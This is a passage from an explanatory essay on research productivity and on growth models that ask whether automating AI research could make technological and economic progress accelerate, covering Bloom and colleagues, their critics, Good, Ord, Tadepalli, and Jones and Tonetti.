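| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% or −7.2% | – |
| Listed companies (sales) | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Only one of the cotton figures rises. The results also hold if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. When λ is 0.75, the annual declines are about three-quarters as large, and research productivity across the economy halves every 17 years instead of every 13.

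Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips have the lowest β apart from that one cotton figure. Research gets harder as the stock of knowledge grows, and chip makers increased that stock by 35 per cent a year because strong demand for computing paid for a rapidly growing research force. Dividing the 7 per cent fall in productivity by the 35 per cent growth gives β = 0.2. For the economy, a fall of about 5 per cent and growth of about 1.5 per cent give a β above 3.

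These estimates do not test the equation, because Bloom and colleagues derive β from the growth of knowledge and the fall in research productivity, and almost any pair of trends would yield some value. The values vary widely, even for the same crop, which suggests that β describes a field in a particular period and cannot safely be assumed constant over the next century.

### Why a constant percentage?

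When Bloom and colleagues claim that "ideas are getting harder to find," they count an idea as whatever raises the output measure by a fixed percentage, rather than as an insight in the ordinary sense. In *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) asked why that should be the benchmark. He also found it unsurprising that innovations add less to well-being when people are already so much richer.

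*Draft for comment* illustrates the problem with a company whose five salespeople each sell $1 million a year. The next year it has ten, each still selling $1 million, so sales double. If the company defined sales productivity as the growth rate of total sales divided by the number of salespeople, measured productivity would halve each time the team and its sales doubled, even though every salesperson sold as much as before.

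Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show how much the result depends on what one idea is assumed to add. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity in chips rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. They also object that Bloom and colleagues switch units. Bloom and colleagues assume that a medical idea adds a fixed number of years of life, because life expectancy has risen in a straight line, but that an agricultural idea adds a fixed percentage to crop yields, which have also risen in a straight line. Choosing the unit so that past progress looks steady makes the result depend only on the number of researchers employed.

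Bloom and colleagues replied to the essay in September 2021, before its publication. They said that ideas have no natural unit, and that they had chosen exponential growth because it underlies more than a century of rising living standards. They added that if some outputs grow only linearly while research effort grows exponentially, exponential growth is even harder to achieve than they had found.

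For chips, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both are describing the same exponents. With β at 0.2, φ is 0.8. If the number of transistors on a chip rises a millionfold, each researcher then adds about 63,000 times as many transistors a year as before, but the percentage gain per researcher falls to about a sixteenth of what it was. Earlier progress made later progress much easier in absolute terms, but keeping up a steady doubling still took more researchers, and progress got harder only in that sense.

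For the economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen even when measured by absolute gains. Guzey and colleagues themselves point out that American productivity has grown by about the same amount each year since 1950. Research effort rose many times over in that period, so the absolute gain per researcher fell. This is why β for the economy is above 1 and φ is negative.

Percentage growth is also the right measure for asking whether knowledge growth accelerates in the strong sense, which concerns the growth rate. If effort is fixed and there is no other feedback, the total feedback exponent, E, equals φ, which is 0.8 for chips, about zero for company sales and −2.4 for the economy. All three are below the threshold of 1 for this kind of acceleration. DeLong's question matters more to people who want to know how much good research does.

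### Are the measurements good enough?

Guzey and colleagues' most damaging criticism concerns total factor productivity, which Bloom and colleagues use to measure ideas in the whole economy. By that measure, US technology shrank by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16 per cent and life expectancy grew by 2.6 years. Italian productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled. Free services such as Wikipedia barely register, and Wikipedia may have reduced measured output by replacing encyclopedias that people used to buy.

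These are good reasons not to treat productivity as a count of discoveries, but the error would have to be implausibly large to overturn the main result. For research productivity to have stayed constant since the 1930s, the true growth rate in the 2000s would have had to be 23 times higher than in the 1930s, or about 42 per cent a year. The size of β is much less certain. If productivity had really grown at a steady 3 per cent a year, β would be about 1.4 instead of 3.

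The count of researchers may also be wrong. Guzey and colleagues show how four adjustments could turn the 18-fold rise for chips into a fall. Counting only semiconductor research cuts the factor from 18 to 8, as Bloom and colleagues also report. Assuming that half of that research went into other uses of semiconductors, such as sensors and solar cells, cuts it to 4. A large loss of talent to software companies would reduce it to 1, and it would fall to 0.5 if ageing firms have become half as effective. Only the first adjustment rests on data about the companies' research. Guzey and colleagues consider it implausible that the number of researchers needed for each doubling stayed constant, and present the exercise as a sign that the estimate is fragile.

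Their doubts about talent are well founded. The wage adjustment works only if pay rises with ability, but pay varies much less than ability does. Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22 per cent more than the average man with a degree. If a few such people leave an industry and many ordinary engineers replace them, spending rises even if the problems are no harder.

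Which firms to count also matters. A semiconductor engineer told Guzey and colleagues that most work in the industry has nothing to do with packing transistors more densely. The chip designers Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia account for about 102,000 of the effective researchers in 2014, but none manufactures its own chips. A Nintil blog post reviewing the same data finds that Intel's research spending dominates the result, and suggests that some companies, including Intel, may have got worse at finding ideas.

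Bloom and colleagues answered the chip criticism by asking whether anyone believes that the number of researchers of constant quality working on Moore's Law was the same in 1975 as in 2005. This is a strong reply to the claim that nothing got harder, but it doesn't defend the figure of 18. Using 8 instead lowers β only from about 0.2 to 0.15.

The other case studies also have weaknesses. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues used the death rate among people who already had the disease, which leaves out gains from prevention, while for heart disease they used the death rate in the whole population, which includes them. In farming, weeds and pests evolve resistance, so plant scientists must keep inventing just to hold yields steady. This does lower research productivity, but because of evolution rather than a shortage of ideas.

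Research productivity is growth divided by research effort, so anything that changes between the laboratory and the market can affect it. Bloom and colleagues mention two other possible causes of its fall. Established firms may spend more on research that protects their position, and governments may have let basic research decline. Reform could reverse any part of the fall due to causes like these, while the exhaustion of easy discoveries would be permanent, but the data do not separate the two.

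Young's explanation largely fails, because research effort rose sharply even within single products. Guzey and colleagues reply that this doesn't settle the wider question, because new fields keep opening as old ones are exhausted. Bloom and colleagues agree that the case studies cannot rule this out, and answer with economy-wide figures. They acknowledge that inventing new products could have stayed as productive as before if a constant number of researchers did it while all the extra researchers improved existing products. However, they know of no model in which a growing economy would behave that way.

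### Harder ideas do not imply stagnation

*Draft for comment* argues that the paper by Bloom and colleagues does not imply that growth must fade, although some readers have taken it that way. The argument is correct under the equation g = λn/β, where a positive β is compatible with any growth rate if effort grows fast enough. Bloom and colleagues present rising effort as the reason exponential growth lasted, as in the case of Moore's Law, where it continued for more than 40 years.

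The timing of growth is another reason to doubt that rising difficulty alone explains a slowdown. If it were the only force, growth would have been fastest in prehistory, when every discovery was still there to make. Growth in the richest countries has slowed over roughly the last half-century, so the cause must be something that changed during that time. *Draft for comment* suggests looking at scientific, corporate and legal institutions, which changed a great deal after the middle of the twentieth century and are not included in the equation.

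The essay is less convincing when it counts on better tools, such as search engines, space telescopes and spreadsheets, to offset the difficulty. These tools are part of the existing stock of knowledge, so φ already includes their effect. The American estimate of β covers 1930 to 2015, so it includes whatever help computers and the internet gave. To change the pattern, new tools would have to help research more than those did.

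### When the supply of researchers slows

Part of the past rise in research effort came from sources that cannot last. Jones (2002) notes that the share of American workers doing research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than three-quarters of 1 per cent. In 1940 less than a quarter of American adults had finished high school, and by 1993 more than 80 per cent had. Shares like these can rise for decades but can't pass 100 per cent, so in the long run effort can grow only as fast as the population. The world's population growth rate has been falling for more than 50 years.

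If growth in research effort in the earlier example drops from 3 per cent a year to 1, growth in knowledge falls gradually from 1 per cent a year towards a third of 1 per cent, and is still 0.56 per cent after 50 years. If the number of researchers instead shrinks by 1 per cent a year for ever, all future research adds up to 100 years of work at today's level, and knowledge never rises more than 59 per cent above where it started.

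Bloom and colleagues call this the Red Queen problem, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. They suggest that slower growth in research effort may have contributed to the worldwide slowdown in productivity in the years before 2017. This conjecture is hard to check because, in the model, a change in effort takes decades to have its full effect on growth.

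Jones sees two forces that could push the other way, according to an abstract on *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*. One is the talent the world has missed because China and India were poor and barriers kept women from becoming inventors. If drawing on it doubled research effort, knowledge in the β = 3 example would end up 26 per cent higher, but growth would return to its old rate once all the new researchers had joined.

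The other is AI that assists or replaces human researchers. A single improvement of this kind would also raise only the level of knowledge. But if each advance in technology keeps making AI researchers cheaper and more numerous, research effort grows because knowledge does. This adds a second feedback to the equation, and the number of people no longer limits n.

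## The case that automated research will make progress accelerate

The idea that machines could supply a growing research force is older than the growth models of Romer and Jones. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, this machine could design a better one. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

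### The step that Good skipped

Good gave a reason to expect that each machine could have a better successor, but not how much better it would be or how long it would take to design. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and its successor scores 110, but each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The scores run 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, and never pass 120. Every machine designs a better one, yet there is no intelligence explosion. Progress would also slow if the improvements stayed the same size but each took longer to find.

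Good discussed returns only once, in terms of money. In 1962 the scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that such a machine could probably be made ultraintelligent for double the cost. Even if he was right about the first machine, his estimate doesn't tell us how hard it would be to improve the tenth.

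In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe a toy model in which a computer runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same computer to run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The number of researchers keeps doubling, but each doubling takes 50 per cent longer than the last.

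If the number of papers needed instead rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Discoveries get harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of researchers, which doubles each time.

### Research effort that grows with knowledge

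The toy model is a special case of Jones's equation, dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β). Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research that a given quantity of computing power yields. If AI does all the research, then effort is computing power multiplied by efficiency:

L = C·A

Doubling the efficiency of the software has the same effect on L as buying twice as many computers. Substituting C·A for L gives

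dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If the amount of computing power stays fixed, δ·C^λ is a constant, and the equation has the form dA/dt = k·A^E with

E = 1 + λ − β

With a fixed number of human researchers, E is 1 − β. Automation adds λ, because better software also enlarges the research force. If β is 0.6 and λ is 0.75, E is 0.4 with human researchers and 1.15 with automated ones, so automation makes the growth rate rise instead of fall. If β is 0.9 with the same λ, automation raises E from 0.1 to 0.85, and the growth rate still falls.

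E is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. In the toy model, λ is 1, and r is about 0.6 in the case that slows down and 1.7 in the case that speeds up.

The loop needs a technology that the researchers run on. Better corn does not produce more plant scientists, so we can't use the β for crops in this formula to draw conclusions about an explosion in farming. Chips come closer to meeting this requirement. Ord points out that Solomonoff's 1985 example already applied the same substitution to Moore's Law, as did a 1999 model by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 for chips, with λ at 1, would give an E of 1.8. But making faster chips also takes factories, capital and time, and faster designers don't automatically provide more of these.

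The modern argument therefore concentrates on software. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, point out that a company can use improved software for research almost immediately, while new hardware takes years. But leaving hardware out lowers r. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. In a software-driven explosion, labour grows but the stock of computers does not, so each doubling of labour achieves less than doubling both would.

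### A sudden jump in effort

Automation could also give research a one-time boost by adding many researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate how many from the number of tokens, or chunks of text, that language models can produce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people who now do research at the leading AI companies.

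This estimate assumes that AI as good as a human expert will cost no more to run than today's systems. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might have to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, 10 million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people, although the running cost would fall as the software improved.

A jump of this kind can produce very fast progress even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that it cuts AI software's doubling time to one month, and that r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year while its growth rate falls. If r is 3 instead, the doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. An outside observer would see rapid change in both cases and might need several doublings to tell them apart.

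### How soon the pace could rise tenfold

Chan and colleagues work through an example of the accelerating case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These values are averages of estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, with wide margins of error. Here λ − β is 0.39, so E is 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

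For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality must double about 8.5 times (log₂(10)/0.39). Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software improvements alone raise training efficiency. The table shows the rest of the calculation.

| Doublings completed | Length of the last doubling (months) | Months since the start | Growth rate compared with the start |
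|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.2 times |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.1 | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.1 | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 times |

Progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months, when the software is about 370 times as good as at the start. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. But the same equation reaches infinity at 19 months, so the fastest progress in the example comes shortly before the equation must fail.

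The result depends on AI doing all the research, computing power and data not running short, and λ and β staying constant while software improves several hundredfold. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because physical limits will stop the improvement, but they don't know how far away those limits are. They also note that economists have tested equations of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year. Davidson and Houlden (2025) present a fuller model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that also includes the jump in pace when automation arrives and the distance to the limits of software.

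Another assumption is that research effort grows in proportion to A. If A measures how efficiently AI runs, this holds because software that needs half the computing power lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. But Ho and Whitfill's figures measure training efficiency, which produces more capable systems instead of more numerous ones. Nobody knows how many extra researchers a more capable system is worth, and Chan and colleagues call the assumption of proportional growth "potentially questionable".

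The value of λ deserves more suspicion than they give it. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies discovery by 2.6, while growth economists usually assume λ is at most 1. One possible explanation is that AI companies increased their computing power and research staff together, so gains attributed to the staff came partly from the computers. Chan and colleagues raise this as a reason r might be too high.

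Suppose r is right but λ is really 1. Then β is 0.72, λ − β is 0.28, and the tenfold rise takes 12 doublings and 23 months. The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates and the difference λ − β determines how quickly, so the example depends on both. If instead β is right and λ is really 1, E falls just below 1 and progress does not accelerate.

Other errors could make estimates of acceleration too low. Most estimates of r leave out the improvements companies make to a model after its main training. A brilliant researcher may also achieve what no number of mediocre ones could. If so, better AI would add more to research than a count of researchers would suggest.

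### Growth that outruns every exponential

Once E is above 1, the standard equation always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this comes from choosing a power of A, and that nothing in the idea of a feedback loop requires it. His main counterexample is

dA/dt = A·log A

The growth rate is log A, which rises with A, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A itself grows only exponentially, so A is finite on every date. If log A doubles every year and A starts at 10, A reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10 quadrillion after four.

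To test whether an equation of this type reaches infinity in finite time, Ord adds up the time each small gain takes. A gain of dA at speed f(A) takes dA/f(A), so the total time from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). This integral is finite when f(A) is A^1.01, so A reaches infinity in finite time, but it is infinite when f(A) is A·log A.

Such growth could occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of A. Ray Kurzweil favoured this equation in 2003 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Ord considers it a narrow case, because almost any increase in the difficulty of discovery would make growth slower than this.

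A measure of AI that grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the third and so on would rise about 310-fold in a year. Its growth rate would still be climbing, but it would never reach infinity. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether a curve will reach infinity, since that depends on its whole future course. An estimate of E above 1 over the past few years is evidence of acceleration during those years, but only weak evidence about what comes later.

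### The time for one trip round the loop

The equations so far also assume that improvement is continuous, with every discovery immediately making the researchers better. In practice, an AI system helps design a successor, which starts work only after people or machines have built it. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

Suppose that each trip round the loop adds the square of the current level, starting from 1. The levels after successive trips are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous version of this rule, with E = 2, reaches infinity in the time of one trip, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. The stepwise version then grows very fast, but its level stays finite after any finite number of trips. If each trip lasts three months, only finitely many fit into any finite period.

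A curve made of steps can therefore reach infinity in a finite time only if the trips shorten toward zero quickly enough. If they last 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, infinitely many fit into six months. If the second, third and fourth trips instead take a half, a third and a quarter as long as the first, and so on, the total time grows without limit, and the curve stays finite however much each trip adds. When the trips do shorten fast enough, the gains don't need to grow, and adding the same amount each time is enough.

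Training a leading AI model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In their tenfold example, the third doubling takes less time than that, and the doubling that begins at the tenfold mark takes two weeks. If improved software joins the research only when a three-month training run ends, with the same exponents and starting speed, software takes nine runs, or 27 months, to improve about 370-fold. The continuous version takes 17 months. Progress still accelerates, from a gain of 40 per cent in the first run to 250 per cent in the ninth, but the improvement never becomes infinite in a finite time.

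The three months could shorten, because companies can improve a model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training reaches a given level of ability sooner. Eth and Davidson suggest that software improvements could keep shortening both training and experiments. Ord accepts that the time could fall by a large factor but thinks it very unlikely to approach zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software tools around it, while others take decades, such as designing the next method of printing chips. Ord expects the loops that take seconds to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

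If each trip around the loop improves AI by a constant percentage and the time per trip can't fall below some minimum, Ord expects growth to start out exponential, at the speed of human research. It would become faster than exponential only while machines were shortening the loop, then return to exponential growth at a much higher rate once the loop could get no shorter. Finally it would flatten out, because algorithms, hardware or training data couldn't be improved any further.

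Ord does not think any of this makes rapid automation safe. If machines did the same research ten times as fast, the shape of the curve would not change, but the world would get a decade of AI progress every year.

### Efficiency and capability

In most of these calculations A stands for efficiency, so Ord describes the result as an "efficiency explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound on what could happen, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But greater efficiency might not be enough for every kind of work. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and unlimited computing power might help little where no good check exists.

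The same improvement can also be infinite on one scale and finite on another. When a system stops making mistakes, the average time between them becomes infinite, but its score on the same tasks only rises to 100 per cent.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) questions whether having more researchers can make up for lower ability at all. Jones's equation adds up research effort as a single quantity, which implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work that a unit of computing power does on those it can do. The tasks depend on one another,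 so doing one very well only partly makes up for doing another badly.

If AI quickly becomes more efficient but no more capable, people must still do the tasks it cannot, which limits total research output. When AI does half of the tasks, unlimited computing power raises output to only about six times what people could do alone, under Tadepalli's baseline assumption about how well tasks can replace one another. When AI does three-quarters, the limit is about 35 times. The limit rises because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. In Eth and Davidson's example, AI takes over 95 per cent of the tasks, so the other 5 per cent get 20 times as much human effort as before.

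Suppose instead that AI learns to do more tasks but doesn't run more efficiently. The same computers must then divide their computing power among more tasks. If there are 1,000 human researchers and the computers can do the work of another 4,000, total effort never exceeds that of 5,000 researchers, however many tasks AI can do. Efficiency gains work like population growth among automated researchers, and without them growth slows, as it does in Jones's model when the number of people is fixed.

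Tadepalli expresses both requirements in terms of the exponents already in use. Let a 1 per cent rise in A raise efficiency by η per cent and shrink the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. Let σ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how easily one task makes up for another. Growth keeps accelerating only if

λη > β and λμ/(1 − σ) > β

In the long run E is 1 + λm − β, where m is the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ). If efficiency rises in proportion to A, η is 1 and the left-hand condition becomes the familiar λ > β. Chan and colleagues start with AI already doing every task, which leaves only the left-hand condition. Tadepalli's version applies earlier, while the share of tasks that AI can do is approaching 100 per cent without reaching it. Acceleration then depends on how fast people's share shrinks, which companies can measure before automation is complete.

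Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulations that vary the inputs across the published estimates, though Tadepalli does not treat this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is usually the weaker condition.

The objection about students and Radford also applies within a single task, because Tadepalli assumes that a cheap, adequate system is as good there as an expensive, outstanding one. An AI with better judgement than any person about which research to pursue therefore counts only as a gain in efficiency on that task, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by such judgement. It also leaves out computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli names as one of the biggest potential obstacles.

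## The case that slow steps will limit the acceleration

In Tadepalli's model, half-automated research has an upper limit because the tasks left to people are what economists call weak links, necessary steps that more of the other steps cannot make up for. Some economists expect weak links to slow the growth of the whole economy long after machines can do most tasks.

### The arithmetic of a weak link

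Picture a team that handles one project at a time. Its drafters could finish Y1 projects a year, and its checkers Y2, if neither group ever had to wait for the other. Each project takes 1/Y1 years to draft and 1/Y2 years to check, so the team's yearly output is

Y = 1/(1/Y1 + 1/Y2)

If drafting and checking each take a year, a project takes two years and output is 0.5 projects a year. A machine that drafts ten times faster raises output to 0.91. A machine that drafts instantly (infinite Y1) raises it only to 1, because checking each project still takes a year.

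The drafters now have nothing to do. If they all learn to check, and twice as many checkers get twice as much done, output reaches 2, four times the original level. A slow step holds a team back less when people can move to it, as Tadepalli assumes they can.

Economists use a more general version of the formula, in which σ again measures how easily one task makes up for another (they call it the elasticity of substitution):

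Y = (Y1^((σ−1)/σ) + Y2^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The drafting team's σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. Whenever σ is below 1, total output stays finite even if the output of every task but one becomes infinite. When σ is 1 or more, infinite output on a single task makes total output infinite.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the general formula to work out what happens when machines perfect a group of tasks and workers stay where they are. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

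(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so if σ is 0.5, unlimited perfect software would make the country about 2 per cent richer. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all the work people do at a computer makes up about a third of the economy. Perfecting that work would raise output by a little under 20 per cent if σ is 0.3, raise it by half if σ is 0.5, and more than triple it if σ is 0.75.

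They prefer 0.3, because most studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital find values well below 1, and in their model those values should be higher than σ. Spending on computers also fits a low σ. A chip holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computing has fallen from about 4.3 per cent to 3.0 per cent since 2000. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown. All this evidence comes from ordinary production, and σ may be different in a research laboratory.

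### When machines do most of the research

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea of weak links to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, machines gradually take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, growth can explode if machines eventually do every task, but bottlenecks may limit it while people still do some of them.

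The growth equation shows how that could happen in AI research. Suppose research needs both automated work, which grows with the efficiency of AI software, and human work, which does not, and the two combine in the same way as drafting and checking. While automated work is scarce, better software raises research effort almost in proportion, so E is close to 1.15, its value under full automation in the earlier example, and progress speeds up. Once the machines are much faster than the people, better software hardly raises effort, so E falls towards 0.4, its value with a fixed number of human researchers, and progress slows down.

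The slow step could be something other than a person, such as the computing power for experiments or a series of experiments that must run one after another. The research group Epoch AI raises the second problem in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the slow step is human verification, and that even if AI does 99 per cent of the execution, the remaining 1 per cent of human oversight prevents infinite growth.

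The limit may be high, however. If verification accounts for 1 per cent of costs and machines perfect everything else, output rises about sevenfold when σ is 0.3 and 100-fold when it is 0.5, even if nobody moves into verification. The argument therefore needs to establish the size of the limit as well as show that some step will stay slow.

### What automation since 1950 suggests

Jones and Tonetti looked at the past to find out how quickly machines take over the remaining steps. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine costs less than a person. At that point the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving while people improve slowly or not at all. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than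 people have at theirs.

Better machines would have added little to productivity if they had kept doing only the tasks they did in 1950. Those tasks would have become so cheap that they made up almost none of the economy's costs, and further improvement in them would hardly have mattered. Jones and Tonetti calculate that freezing automation at its 1950 level would have removed 87 per cent of productivity growth in American business up to 2023. The calculation assumes that machines would have improved at the same pace, though Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that researchers would probably have changed what they worked on.

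To do this accounting, they needed to know what share of tasks machines performed in each decade, which official statistics don't record. They estimated it using Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. Its answers imply that machines did about a third of business tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, taking over roughly 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

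Jones and Tonetti themselves call this measurement "heroic". They plan to repeat the exercise many times, which will show whether the tool gives consistent answers but not whether those answers are right. The results depend heavily on the answers. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, their advantage would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth in that case. The loss also depends on σ, rising from 57 per cent of productivity growth when σ is 0.1 to 134 per cent when σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity had fallen.

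The paper is also a preliminary draft. In February 2026, Jones and Tonetti presented an earlier version that attributed about half of past growth to automation, according to *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of the talk. The figure of 87 per cent is less certain than the broad finding that growth came from giving machines new tasks as well as improving them on old ones.

### Two simulated futures

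Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. In their model, a fixed share of output pays for research, and new ideas improve the machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and therefore research spending. Discovery gets harder at roughly the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the American economy, with a β of 3. They run one simulation in which machines keep improving as they have across American business, and another in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

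| | Continues the past | Behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Long-run E | about 0.85 | about 4.2 |
| Eventual outcome | growth of about 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |

The last two rows assume that the share of tasks people do shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The values of E in the growth equation are converted from Jones and Tonetti's measure of feedback, a ratio that must exceed 1 for growth to explode. The ratio is 0.95 in the first simulation and 2.06 in the second.

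In the economy that continues its past trends, growth rises for many decades even though E is below 1. This acceleration depends on the population continuing to grow by 1 per cent a year, so it is not self-sustaining. It is also very slow, with incomes in 2060 only 13 per cent higher than they would have been with constant growth. The eventual growth rate of 19 per cent is sensitive to the feedback ratio, and would be 9 per cent if the ratio were 0.9 instead of 0.95.

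In the simulated economy that behaves like the computer industry, the feedback is strong enough for an explosion, but machines still take about 40 years to remove the weak links. The simulation also starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual American rate, so it describes a country where machines have already begun to improve faster everywhere. Jones and Tonetti have kept revising the numbers, and Jones's slides from May 2026 show growth in this scenario reaching 13 per cent instead of nearly 10.

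Both futures change if people must always do some of the tasks. If that share is 3 per cent, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the scenario where the economy continues its past trends, growth looks the same as it would under full automation for about 75 years, so people could learn almost nothing from growth statistics about which future was coming.

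Dangers can grow quickly even when benefits grow slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that damaging one link can break a chain, even though strengthening it requires improving nearly all of them. An AI that is superhuman at writing software but mediocre at everything else might do little for economic growth and still help a criminal hack the financial system.

### Why AI researchers reject the calibration

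In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the model as a way of measuring past automation but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform growth quickly. He argues that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that an economist could have built it from ideas familiar ten years ago. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves work on every task, so researchers in it can't concentrate on the steps that hold everything else back. It also can't represent AI that improves itself faster than other technologies improve.

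The point about self-improvement is stronger. Chan and colleagues expect software to pull ahead because AI companies can immediately apply it to their own research, and a model with one stock of ideas rules this out by assumption. The point about bottlenecks is weaker because firms have always had a reason to automate their most expensive tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that they did so, and the 1.7 per cent a year reflects that effort.

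Coey also suspects that estimates based on past data may not hold once AI changes research. If AI helps scientists find and recombine earlier work, the spillover exponent φ could rise, and if it helps them choose which experiments to run, so could λ. Companies might also buy as many digital workers as they could afford, relieving the shortage of human labour. In the model, machines can already replace people completely on any task they do well enough, so digital workers would matter mainly by speeding up automation. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than modelling them.

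Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones about speed in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040 and thinks nearly all of the difference from Jones comes from one forecast, that by around 2030 robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person. That would include any economically important tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list of jobs that people may keep for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or looking after a confused patient through the night. The post argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human. That is too strong, because a shortage of energy, which the blogger expects to limit growth, slows output through the same formula. The 2030 forecast also assumes that a trend in computer-based tasks will extend to physical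 ones.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback in more detail and also finds that growth can explode despite bottlenecks, if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. In its model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of discovery. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

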